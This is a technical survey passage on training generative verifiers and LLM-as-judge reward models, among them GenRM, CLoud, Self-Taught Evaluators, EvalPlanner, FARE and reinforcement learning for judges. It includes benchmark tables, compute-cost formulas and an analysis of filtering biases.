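Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues needed examples of good critiques to train GenRM-CoT. For grade-school math, they showed Gemini 1.0 Pro a correct solution while it wrote critiques of other solutions, then kept the critiques that ended in the right verdict. They provided the correct solution because a model that guesses is right half the time, so filtering by verdict alone would let many bad critiques through. The verifier was trained on the critiques they kept without seeing the correct solution, since it would not have one in use. For the algorithmic tasks, they used a program to generate flawless critiques.

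*Generative Verifiers* also mixed correct solutions into the training data, so that one model learned both to solve problems and to check them. This improved verification on every task, although adding too many solutions made it worse. CLoud's separate scoring head makes this shared training harder.

### Both readouts on one wrong solution

One example in the GenRM paper concerns a man who cancels a $60 cable package. He subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at a 20% discount. The bundle costs $16, so his new total is $26 and he saves $34. The solution being evaluated misses the word "each" and applies the discount to $10 instead of $20, which gives $8 for the bundle and $42 in savings.

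A conventional verifier, trained as a classifier without written reasoning, gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM-CoT calculated that the bundle should cost $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

The calculation behind such a score is short. The last layer of a language model assigns a number, called a logit, to every possible next word. Suppose that after the critique the logit is 1.0 for "Yes" and 5.0 for "No", and that all other words are negligible. The score is then

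$$\frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0} + e^{5.0}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4}} \approx 0.018.$$

If the critique had missed the error, the two logits might have been the other way round, and the score would have been 0.982.

CLoud would write a similar critique, such as that the bundle price is wrong and so is the final answer. Its scoring head might then output −1.5. As with any Bradley-Terry score, only the difference from another response's score matters. If a correct solution to the same problem gets 0.7, the difference is 2.2, and the predicted probability that the correct solution is better is $\sigma(2.2) \approx 0.90$. If the critique misses the error, the wrong solution might get 0.6, and the probability would drop to $\sigma(0.1) \approx 0.52$.

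Both models would pick the correct solution here if their critiques identify the mistake. If every candidate is wrong, GenRM can give all of them a low probability, and a system could respond by sampling more solutions. CLoud's scores are only relative, so a system couldn't use them to tell that every candidate is wrong.

A critique can also find an error without leading to a confident verdict. On a competition problem about the equation of a line, GenRM-CoT identified an algebra error but gave the solution an average score of 0.438. The conventional verifier gave the same solution 0.827.

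### GenRM's results on math and algorithmic tasks

The algorithmic tasks were sorting words and joining the last letters of the words in a list. Verifiers with 2 billion parameters trained on lists of two to four words and then judged solutions for lists of five or six. Best-of-N selection with GenRM-CoT raised the share of solved problems from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved with the same candidates.

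For math, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions, and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters checked them. The largest verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Without further training, it also raised the share from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

These figures make GenRM's advantage look larger than it is, because any decent verifier gains a lot from having 32 solutions to choose from. The results on four math subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, include both the accuracy of a single sampled answer and that of a conventional verifier:

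| MMLU subject | One answer | Conventional verifier | GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

The conventional verifier alone would have produced 12 of the 16 points gained in abstract algebra. GenRM's additional gain grows with difficulty, but it amounts to only three or four questions in the last two subjects, which have 100 questions each. The advantage was clearer on MATH, where GenRM-CoT needed about five solutions per problem to match the conventional verifier with 32.

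Nearly all of this advantage came from the reasoning. Without a critique, GenRM did about as well as the conventional verifier or slightly better, so replacing the scoring layer with the probability of the word "Yes" made little difference. Others have still found this way of scoring useful. For example, *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning across many domains, uses a generative verifier's confidence as the reward and trains the verifier without step-by-step critiques. The verifier compares each answer with a reference answer, which makes reasoning less necessary.

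Training also mattered, since the fine-tuned Gemma verifiers beat Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model that the team prompted to check solutions in the same way, with the same number of votes. Verification also improved when the team gave Gemini a correct solution to use in writing the training critiques, and when the training data had several critiques of each solution. The team suspects that training on several critiques keeps the verifier from copying the errors in any one of them.

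### The same idea for preferences

Training GenRM requires labels showing which solutions are correct, and most requests have no such label. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to preference pairs two months later and also called its version GenRM. The model takes both responses, generates reasoning about them, and ends with a token that names the better one.

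"Generative Reward Models" started with Llama 3.1 8B and had it judge pairs of responses with known labels. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct judgments did not improve accuracy, which was 67.4% on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests, compared with 67.8% without training. Using direct preference optimization to favor reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that led to the wrong one raised accuracy to 73.9%, about the same as a Bradley-Terry model.

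The reasoning helped most on unfamiliar material. The following models, apart from the prompted judge, trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of math, code and logic problems:

| Model | UltraInteract test pairs | RewardBench, Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B as a prompted judge | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Bradley-Terry model | about 94 | below 50 |
| Generative model, verdict only | about 94 | 70.8 |
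| Generative model, reasoning first | 90.2 | 87.2 |

The Bradley-Terry model was excellent on problems like those in its training data but worse than guessing on other reasoning problems. It had presumably learned features that identified good answers only in UltraInteract. The reasoning model scored about four points lower on familiar problems but was the only trained model to beat the prompted judge on new ones.

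The gain was smaller for the models trained on general requests, where the reasoning model scored 81.9% on RewardBench and the verdict-only model scored 78.9%. But the reasoning model's score comes from a majority vote over 32 judgments, and Mahan and colleagues attribute 3.8 points to voting. With a single judgment, it would have scored about the same as the verdict-only model.

This team also found that a model learns best from its own reasoning. Llama models trained entirely on GPT-4's critiques scored 70.5% on RewardBench, compared with about 77% for those trained on their own. Using GPT-4's critiques in only the first round of training and the model's own in later rounds raised the score to 78.3%. CLoud's two stages follow the same order. However, the GenRM verifiers learned from Gemini's critiques and still did well on harder problems, possibly because their training data was filtered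 for correct verdicts and included several critiques per solution.

### When critiques help

A critique can only improve a score if it is accurate enough. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the critique's source matters. In its experiments, a language model separate from the reward model critiques each response. A scalar reward model then takes the response and critique together as input, both in training and in use.

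They trained reward models on 5,000 human-labeled pairs, with critiques from six different language models and three different starting points for the reward model. Llama 2 7B and Command 35B were base models, and Command R was a version of Command 35B that had already gone through preference training. Averaging the four RewardBench categories equally gives these results:

| Source of critiques | Llama 2 7B | Command 35B | Command R |
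|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R+ (103B) | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the base models' scores by 8 and 12 points. The paper's text reports gains of 16 and 14 points, which don't match its category scores. For Command R, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the score by only about 1 point, and weaker critiques lowered it by about 8. A reward model that is already accurate gains little from critiques, and bad ones can make it less accurate.

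The benefit of critiques also shrinks as the amount of preference data grows. Ye and colleagues found that 5,000 pairs with critiques from GPT-4 Turbo were worth more than 200,000 pairs without critiques, so they claim that one good critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. With critiques from Command R+, 5,000 pairs matched only about 90,000. When they trained on 200,000 pairs, adding Command R+ critiques made little difference to the average score, although it still helped on adversarial pairs.

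The figure of 40 reflects how poor a reward model is after 5,000 pairs as much as it reflects the value of critiques. At that size, nearly all of the reward models scored below 40% on RewardBench's Chat category, which is worse than guessing. With 10,000 pairs, accuracy on Chat reached 91%. A system that needs GPT-4 Turbo to critique every response also relies partly on GPT-4 Turbo's judgment.

Ye's team tried to rule out that last explanation by asking Command R+ to rate responses directly from 0 to 10. It ranked only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs correctly, or 36.9% when it wrote a critique first. Both results were far below those of reward models that read its critiques. But a pair counted as correct only if the preferred response got a higher rating, so every tie was an error. Results so far below 50% probably reflect many ties, and they are weak evidence about how well Command R+ can judge.

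The quality of critiques also influenced the design of the MM-RLHF reward model (2025), which applies CLoud's design to questions about images and video. Human annotators had explained their ratings only briefly, so the developers used GPT-4o to expand these notes into fuller critiques, then trained the critique head on them. People remain a useful source of critiques. OpenAI's early paper *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but that human critiques were still considerably better. *EnGRICH* (2026) splits a model's critique into individual claims to compare them with human feedback.

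The most direct test of CLoud against a scalar model comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues, the team behind DeepSeek-GRM. They rebuilt both designs on Gemma 2 27B and trained them on the same data:

| Benchmark | Scalar model | CLoud |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| PPE, human preference | 68.3 | 67.1 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| RMB | 57.9 | 63.4 |
| Overall | 68.6 | 68.7 |

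CLoud no longer has the five-point advantage reported in its original paper. It is ahead on RMB but trails by four points on PPE's correctness questions, where checking the answer in writing should help most. Incorrect critiques may explain this deficit. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had objected that CLoud's training doesn't filter them out, and predicted that this would hurt on reasoning tasks. The loss of the overall advantage also fits Ye's finding that critiques add less when there is plenty of preference data.

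More recent evidence suggests that reasoning makes judges more accurate, but that imitating critiques is a poor way to teach it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that, at every size tested, creative-writing judges that reasoned first were more accurate than those that only answered. Training one judge to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised its accuracy from 60.0% to just 64.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. The starting model also matters for reinforcement learning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a failed attempt to train a generative reward model from Llama 3.3 70B, followed by success only after switching to a related model that already reasoned before it answered.

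### The cost of verification

Written verification uses a lot of compute that could instead go toward generating more solutions. On problems with a definite answer, a system can use self-consistency, which samples many solutions and returns the most common answer, without a reward model. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared self-consistency with generative verification at equal compute. Two of its lead authors, Bansal and Hosseini, had also worked on GenRM.

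Let $S$ be the number of solutions, $V$ the number of critiques per solution, and $\lambda$ the length of a critique relative to a solution. If the same model writes both, the total cost, measured in solutions, is

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V).$$

The fine-tuned verifiers could write critiques twice as long as a solution, so $\lambda = 2$. Writing one solution and checking it with 32 critiques takes 1 + 64 = 65 units of compute. Four verified solutions therefore take as much compute as 260 unverified ones.

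Earlier comparisons had counted only solutions. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 critiques per solution matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions on MATH. But a quarter of the solutions at 65 times the price is about 16 times the compute. Across the combinations of $S$ and $V$ that the team tried, verification first caught up at 8 times the compute. The results for other models and tests were similar:

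| Model and test | Verifier | Compute needed to match self-consistency's best result | Largest reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | Almost double at 256× |

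AIME is a harder competition for high-school students, and QwQ-32B is a model trained to reason at length. Verification eventually does better because self-consistency stops improving, at around 128 solutions for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. If the most common answer is wrong, sampling more solutions doesn't correct it. A verifier can still select a correct answer that appears rarely, which is why it helps most on hard problems. On the most difficult level of MATH, verification improved on self-consistency by up to 30% in relative terms.

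The exact gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. The MATH subset had 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most about five problems. The subset of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had 64 problems, so the gain of 2.5% at 256 times the compute is fewer than two problems. The general pattern is more reliable, since it appeared with every model and test.

Singhi and colleagues also measured how best to divide a large compute budget between sampling solutions and critiquing them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grew with compute $C$ as $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of critiques per solution grew as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

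One of several replies to the objection comes from the same paper. A fine-tuned verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted one needed to reach the same accuracy, so better verifiers may further reduce the compute needed. Most of the paper's settings needed at least 32 critiques to do well, which suggests that single critiques were unreliable.

The verifier can also be smaller than the model that solves the problems, as it probably was when Gemma checked Gemini's solutions. If the verifier has a fraction $\rho$ of the solver's parameters, the total compute becomes $S(1 + \rho\lambda V)$. With $\rho = 0.1$ and the same 32 critiques, a verified solution takes 7.4 units of compute instead of 65. If verification needs a quarter as many solutions as self-consistency, it would then use less than twice the compute, provided the small verifier is as accurate as the large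 one.

The two methods can also be combined by adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and returning the answer with the highest total. On MATH, this weighted vote needed 2.5 times as many solutions with a conventional verifier as with GenRM-CoT to reach the same accuracy. Singhi's comparison omits conventional verifiers, which would add only one forward pass per solution and may be the better choice when written critiques would use too much of the compute budget.

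Finally, self-consistency works only when a program can tell which answers match. Two hundred replies to the question about dogs and chocolate might agree in substance but would all be worded differently, and a poem or a business plan has no common answer to count. The compute-matched results therefore apply to math and multiple-choice questions. A developer who needs to score open-ended responses still has to choose between a scalar reward model and one that writes critiques.

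## Self-Taught Evaluators and training without human labels

CLoud learned from pairs that a much larger model had labeled, and GenRM learned from solutions marked right or wrong. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a way to train a judge that writes out its reasoning, without collecting any labels. A language model writes pairs of responses in which one is meant to be worse, and the intended ranking serves as the label. The judge then learns from its own written judgments of those pairs.

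### The training loop

The judge starts as Llama-3-70B-Instruct, prompted to compare two responses. A second model, Mixtral 22Bx8 Instruct, prepares the data. Training has six steps:

1. Mixtral sorts user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, into categories. The team kept 20,582 prompts in the reasoning category, expecting them to be hard.
2. Mixtral answers each prompt normally. This response is the intended winner.
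3. Mixtral changes the prompt into a closely related one with a different meaning and answers that one as well as it can. This response is the intended loser.
4. The current judge compares the two responses 15 times, each time writing its reasoning before its verdict.
5. A filter removes every judgment that picks the intended loser and keeps one of the others at random. If all 15 are wrong, it drops the pair.
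6. The team fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original Llama model on the kept judgments, with equal numbers of A and B verdicts. The result becomes the judge for the next round, which begins at step 4.

For example, if the question is whether a dog can have chocolate, Mixtral might answer that chocolate is poisonous to dogs and that the owner should call a vet. It then changes the question to whether a dog can have carrots, and answers that small pieces make a healthy snack. This is good advice, but it doesn't answer the original question. If the judge picks the chocolate answer in 11 of 15 judgments and the carrot answer in the other four because of its friendly tone, the filter removes those four and keeps one of the 11 as a training example.

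Changing the prompt worked better than asking for a bad response. The judge scored 83.8 on RewardBench with the first method and 80.7 with the second. A good answer to the wrong question is probably harder to spot than a deliberately bad answer, so the judge learns more from it.

### Results by round

Five rounds of training raised the judge's RewardBench score by almost 13 points. The human labels in the last two rows come from HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 annotations.

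| Judge | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Round 5, majority of 32 judgments | 88.7 | 96.9 | 84.0 | 91.5 | 82.5 |
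| Human labels, one round | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

The headline comparison is between a score of 88.3 after five rounds of training on synthetic data and 85.6 after one round on human labels. Human labels led by almost two points after one round each, but synthetic data led by 0.7 after four rounds each. A scalar reward model that NVIDIA built from Llama 3 70B and HelpSteer2 scored 88.8. Synthetic pairs therefore matched this set of human labels without clearly beating it. Mixing the two sources added almost nothing, with the best mixtures scoring 85.8 after one round. The Skywork-Reward-V2 pipeline gained much more from human labels by using them to guide machine labeling.

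Most of the later improvement came from Chat Hard, where the score rose by 15 points after the first round. The Reasoning score fell slightly over the same rounds, even though every training prompt came from the reasoning category. Chat Hard includes many adversarial pairs in which the rejected response answers a related but different instruction, much like the responses meant to lose in training. The judge may therefore have become especially good at spotting that one kind of error.

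The gain on human judgments was also smaller. Agreement with human votes on MT-Bench rose from 77.8% to 79.0% in the first round and was 78.9% after the fifth. On HelpSteer2's validation pairs, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

### Why the loop can work

A judge that labels its own training data learns to repeat its mistakes. If it judges 75% of pairs correctly, a quarter of its labels are wrong. In Meta's method, the label comes from how the pair was written, so the share of wrong labels doesn't depend on the judge's skill. If the intended winner is better in 95% of pairs, that judge can learn from labels that are 95% accurate. Writing such a pair is also easier than judging one, because the model only has to answer two different questions.

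The method then uses the label to sort the judge's own attempts at reasoning by whether their verdicts match it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct could already produce a sound comparison some of the time, and fine-tuning made such comparisons more frequent. The method therefore needs a capable starting model, which Wang and colleagues say must already be reasonably aligned with human preferences. Llama had been trained on human feedback, so human labels still contributed indirectly.

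The first round also relied on a second judge, Mixtral, which wrote the judgments for that round. Llama wrote them in later rounds. When Llama judged Mixtral's responses itself in the first round, the score reached only 80.0, so nearly half of that round's gain depended on Mixtral's judgments. This conflicts with Mahan and colleagues' finding that a judge learns best from its own reasoning.

### When the intended loser is just as good

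A good answer to the altered prompt can also be a good answer to the original. Suppose Mixtral had changed the chocolate question to "Is dark chocolate worse for dogs than milk chocolate?" A good reply would explain that both are poisonous and that the owner should call a vet, which also answers the original question.

In one training example printed in the paper, the user asks for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000. Both responses give 35%, with the same formula and steps. The judge describes both as accurate, then picks A because it uses the phrase "percentage difference" and B uses "percentage calculation". Fine-tuning on this example teaches the judge to invent a reason for a preference that has no basis.

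The filter rarely removes such pairs. If the judge picks the intended winner with probability $p$, the pair survives 15 attempts with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^{15}.$$

For two equally good responses, $p$ is about one half and the pair passes the filter 99.997% of the time. If the intended loser is actually better and the judge picks the intended winner only 10% of the time, the pair still passes 79% of the time, and the retained example contains an argument for the worse response. One printed example isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but with pass rates this high, the filter can't be relied on to prevent it.

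### Constructed errors and real ones

A policy that gets the chocolate question wrong will probably claim, fluently and on topic, that a small piece is harmless, rather than talk about carrots. A judge can learn to reject the carrot answer by checking whether a response addresses the question, without getting better at checking facts.

Tests with real mistakes support this concern. *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a version of the Self-Taught Evaluator that had reached 90.0 on RewardBench. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, it scored 48.3%, compared with 50.3% for Llama 3.1 70B without the evaluator training. Guessing would score 25%, because the judge has to pick the right response in both presentation orders. The benchmark is small, but the scores show no sign that the training improved the model's ability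 to judge correctness.

Wang and colleagues also trained a judge on real errors, using a model's correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school math problems. One round of training raised the Reasoning score on RewardBench from 78.5 to 83.0, compared with 81.6 for the altered prompts. The altered prompts led to much better scores on Chat Hard and overall, so the judge mostly learned to recognize errors like the ones it was trained on.

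The same pattern appeared in judges of image descriptions. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that takes images as input. For open-ended questions, the model changed details in its own answers, such as the color of an object, to create versions that were meant to be worse. For questions with short answers, it sampled 16 answers and treated the most common one as correct. Four rounds raised accuracy from 38.3% to 53.8% on VL-RewardBench, but only from 49.9% to 53.9% on Multimodal RewardBench. Safety accuracy on the second benchmark rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, probably because the training pairs contained no deliberately harmful responses.

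### What filtering does to hard cases and biases

A filter that keeps only successful judgments removes the pairs that the judge finds hardest. Few pairs are lost when the judge gets 15 attempts and the rule is lenient. Lin and colleagues used a stricter rule that required the right verdict in both orders of the responses. Their filter kept 19% of the data in the first round and 43% by the fourth. The judge therefore got harder pairs to train on as it improved, but more than half of the data still went unused.

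The filter also can't distinguish a hard pair from a mislabeled one, because the judge rarely picks the intended winner for either. A stricter filter therefore removes more bad labels but also more of the examples that could teach the judge something new.

Filtering can also strengthen a bias. Suppose a share $s$ of the judge's judgments rest on a shortcut, such as preferring the longer response, and the rest have accuracy $a$. Let $q$ be the share of training pairs in which the shortcut picks the intended winner. If the filter keeps one correct judgment per pair at random, the share of kept judgments that rest on the shortcut is approximately

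$$s' = q \cdot \frac{s}{s + (1 - s)\,a}.$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $a = 0.8$, a shortcut that works on 60% of the pairs falls from 30% of the judgments to 21%. One that works on 98% rises to 34%, and the next round begins from that higher share. A shortcut's share grows only if it works on more than 86% of the pairs, so the loop weakens most biases and strengthens those that match the constructed labels almost perfectly. A bias could match them that well if the two responses in a pair differ consistently in style, which is possible because Mixtral writes them from different instructions. Before training, a developer can check for this by measuring how often simple rules, such as "pick the longer response", select the intended winner.

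The published evidence on position bias is mixed. Training data with balanced verdicts should discourage the judge from favoring one position. On HelpSteer2's validation pairs, accuracy averaged over the two orders rose by 5.5 points over five rounds, but the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by only 4.1. These figures imply that the share judged correctly in just one order went from 18% to about 21%. That increase may be noise, but it is not the expected reduction. On RewardBench, the final judge was right 91.1% of the time when the better response came second and 85.5% when it came first.

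There is also some direct evidence that bad reasoning passes the filter. Lin and colleagues describe a case where the model picked the right response for its style and missed a transcription error in the other one. They also compared 20 judgments from early and later rounds without knowing which round each came from. The later reasoning was better in 55% of cases and the earlier in 10%, so the loop improved the reasoning, although the sample is tiny.

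### EvalPlanner and learning from wrong judgments

EvalPlanner, the judge that Saha's team developed, changes both the form of the judgment and how the training uses failures. It first writes a plan for evaluating responses to the prompt, without seeing the responses. It then carries out the plan on the two responses and gives a verdict. For a plan $z$, an execution $e$ and a verdict $l$, the probability of the whole judgment is

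$$P(z, e, l \mid x, y_A, y_B) = P(z \mid x)\; P(e \mid x, y_A, y_B, z)\; P(l \mid x, y_A, y_B, z, e).$$

For the chocolate question, the plan might be to check whether a response names the danger, then whether it tells the owner what to do. The execution applies both checks to each response.

The team reused 17,588 pairs from Self-Taught Evaluators and added 4,141 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to MATH problems, which have known answers. The model writes five plans for each pair and carries out each plan eight times, four times with the pair in each order. It first learns to imitate correct judgments on 5,000 pairs. Two rounds of direct preference optimization then make correct judgments more likely relative to incorrect ones. The second round uses new pairs and fresh judgments from the improved model.

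| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B, untrained | Self-Taught Evaluator | EvalPlanner, from Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B, untrained | EvalPlanner, from Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 84.0 | 90.0 | 93.9 | 85.4 | 93.8 |
| RM-Bench | 64.9 | 73.6 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 82.1 |
| FollowBenchEval | 44.4 | 46.8 | 56.6 | 52.2 | 65.4 |
| JudgeBench | 50.3 | 48.3 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 56.6 |

FollowBenchEval contains 205 response pairs in which only one response meets every constraint in the prompt. On all the benchmarks except RewardBench, the judge has to pick the better response in both presentation orders. EvalPlanner improves on the Self-Taught Evaluator on every benchmark. On JudgeBench, however, the EvalPlanner version built on Llama 3.1 beats its untrained starting model by only 0.6 points, compared with 8 points for the version built on Llama 3.3.

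An experiment with 2,500 math prompts measured the effect of each training stage. The untrained model scored 84.0 on RewardBench, a version trained to give only verdicts scored 86.2, and one trained to imitate correct plans and executions scored 86.8. Adding preference optimization, which uses wrong judgments as negative examples, raised the score to 90.5 and accounted for most of the gain. The Self-Taught Evaluator discards these wrong judgments.

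The contribution of planning is less certain. Free-form plans scored 86.8 after imitation, compared with 83.9 for plans restricted to a list of criteria. Saha and colleagues describe preference optimization as improving both plans and executions, but their formula for the training pairs matches correct and incorrect executions of the same plan. Direct preference optimization depends on the difference

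$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(z, e^{+})}{\pi_0(z, e^{+})} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(z, e^{-})}{\pi_0(z, e^{-})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before that stage, and $e^{+}$ and $e^{-}$ are the correct and incorrect executions with their verdicts. The plan's own probability appears in both terms and cancels. This stage therefore trains the model to carry out plans, and can change the plans themselves only as a side effect.

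The method also seems to need a large model. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists JudgeBench scores of 30.2% for an 8-billion-parameter EvalPlanner, which is not far above guessing, and 56.6% for a 70-billion-parameter one.

### FARE and training on millions of examples

Xu's team at Salesforce objected that the Self-Taught Evaluator learns from only one model's responses and only from pairwise comparisons. They trained their own judges, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples of five tasks: comparing pairs of responses, rating single responses, finding the wrong step in a solution, checking answers against a reference, and checking answers without one.

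About 1.4 million of the examples came from existing datasets with labels from people or language models, so FARE is not label-free. The team made some of the rest by inserting errors into correct function calls, such as an argument of the wrong type. They made the others by sampling up to 20 responses per question from 12 models and grading them against known answers. The graded responses contain mistakes that models actually make, which addresses the main weakness of altered prompts.

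The training loop is simpler than EvalPlanner's. For each example in a new batch, the current judge writes four judgments, and the team picks one of the correct ones at random and fine-tunes the judge on it. Unlike with the Self-Taught Evaluator, each round of training starts from the judge's current weights and uses new examples. With four attempts, an example that the judge gets right 10% of the time is kept only 34% of the time, so this filter drops more hard examples than one with 15 attempts.

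FARE-8B started from a base version of Qwen3-8B after brief fine-tuning on a larger model's outputs, and FARE-20B started from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B. The table also includes the standard version of Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | FARE-8B's starting model | FARE-8B | Qwen3-8B, standard | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.3 | 55.7 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 60.5 | 63.8 | 64.8 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
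| RM-Bench | 78.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 89.9 | 90.5 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 59.7 | 80.3 | 64.8 | 61.3 | 76.7 |
| ProcessBench (wrong steps in math) | 38.3 | 63.5 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 84.4 |

The gains are largest on tool use and on finding wrong steps, tasks for which the starting models had probably seen little training data. On PPE and RM-Bench, FARE-8B is slightly worse than the standard Qwen3-8B, which had no special training as a judge. FARE-20B's high scores on these two benchmarks come much more from its starting model, gpt-oss-20B, than from training on the 2.5 million examples.

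Other results also suggest that imitation gains little from more data. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a plain generative judge on 9,000 labeled examples, starting from Qwen3-8B, the same base model as FARE-8B. The plain judge averaged 73.3 on their five benchmarks, compared with 75.9 for FARE-8B. Reinforcement learning on another 21,000 examples raised the plain judge's average to 76.9. The training data differed in other ways, and FARE covers tasks these benchmarks don't test, but 30,000 examples were enough to match it on ordinary comparisons. J1, described in the next section, also uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation.

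### An outside auditor

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, October 2026) addressed two weaknesses of the loop by using other models. Its judges decide whether a single response meets one criterion, such as being free of hallucinations. For each labeled response, the team had DeepSeek-V3.2 write a counterpart that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two in both orders, and the team kept the pair only if both verdicts matched the intended label. This check should catch pairs like the two identical percentage calculations, because when two responses don't really differ, a model will often change its verdict with their order.

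The student model, Qwen3-8B, generated its own reasoning for the labeled responses when it could reach the right verdict. When it couldn't, the team used DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the hard cases stayed in the training data.

The judges averaged 90.4 across six criteria on a version of F1 that weights both labels equally, compared with 87.9 when trained on the labeled responses alone. The difference reflects the whole set of constructed pairs, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of auditing them. Gemini 3.6 Flash, without training, scored 78.6. Much of that 12-point gap may come from the trained judges having learned how these datasets assign labels, since the test responses came from the same datasets as the training data. The untrained Qwen3-8B was only four points behind Gemini.

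## Reward Reasoning Models and reinforcement learning for judges

The judges in the previous section learn in rounds of thousands of judgments. With reinforcement learning, the judge writes only a few judgments, receives a reward for each, and updates its weights before moving on to new pairs.

Three teams published judges trained this way in May 2025. A preference pair comes with a label but no example of good reasoning, so all three relied mainly on outcome rewards, which depend only on the verdict.

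### GRPO for a judge

For each preference pair, the current judge writes a group of $G$ judgments. A program reads the verdict from each one and assigns a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the verdict is right and −1 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average reward $\bar{r}$ and divides the result by $D$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives the judgment's advantage:

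$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{D}.$$

GRPO makes every token of a judgment more likely if the judgment's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. It also limits how far one update can change the probabilities, and usually penalizes drifting from the starting judge.

Suppose the judge writes eight judgments of the two answers about dogs and chocolate, and six of them pick the correct answer. The mean reward is $(6 - 2)/8 = 0.5$ and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.87 = 0.58$, and each wrong one gets $(-1 - 0.5)/0.87 = -1.73$. The two wrong judgments together therefore have as much weight as the six correct ones.

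If a share $p$ of the group is right, the two advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A single correct judgment among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, so the judge learns a lot from a rare success on a hard pair. The drawback is that when a label wrongly favors the worse answer, a lone judgment in favor of that answer gets the same large advantage.

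When all eight judgments are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the pair. This happens 10% of the time for a judge that is right on 75% of its attempts at a pair, and 66% of the time for one that is right on 95%. As the judge improves, more of its training data becomes useless, and it needs harder pairs.

### The Reward Reasoning Model

*Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025) trained judges called RRM with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They started from versions of Qwen that had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. RRM reads a prompt and exactly two responses, reasons about them and must then name a winner. The reward is 1 if it picks the correct response and −1 otherwise.

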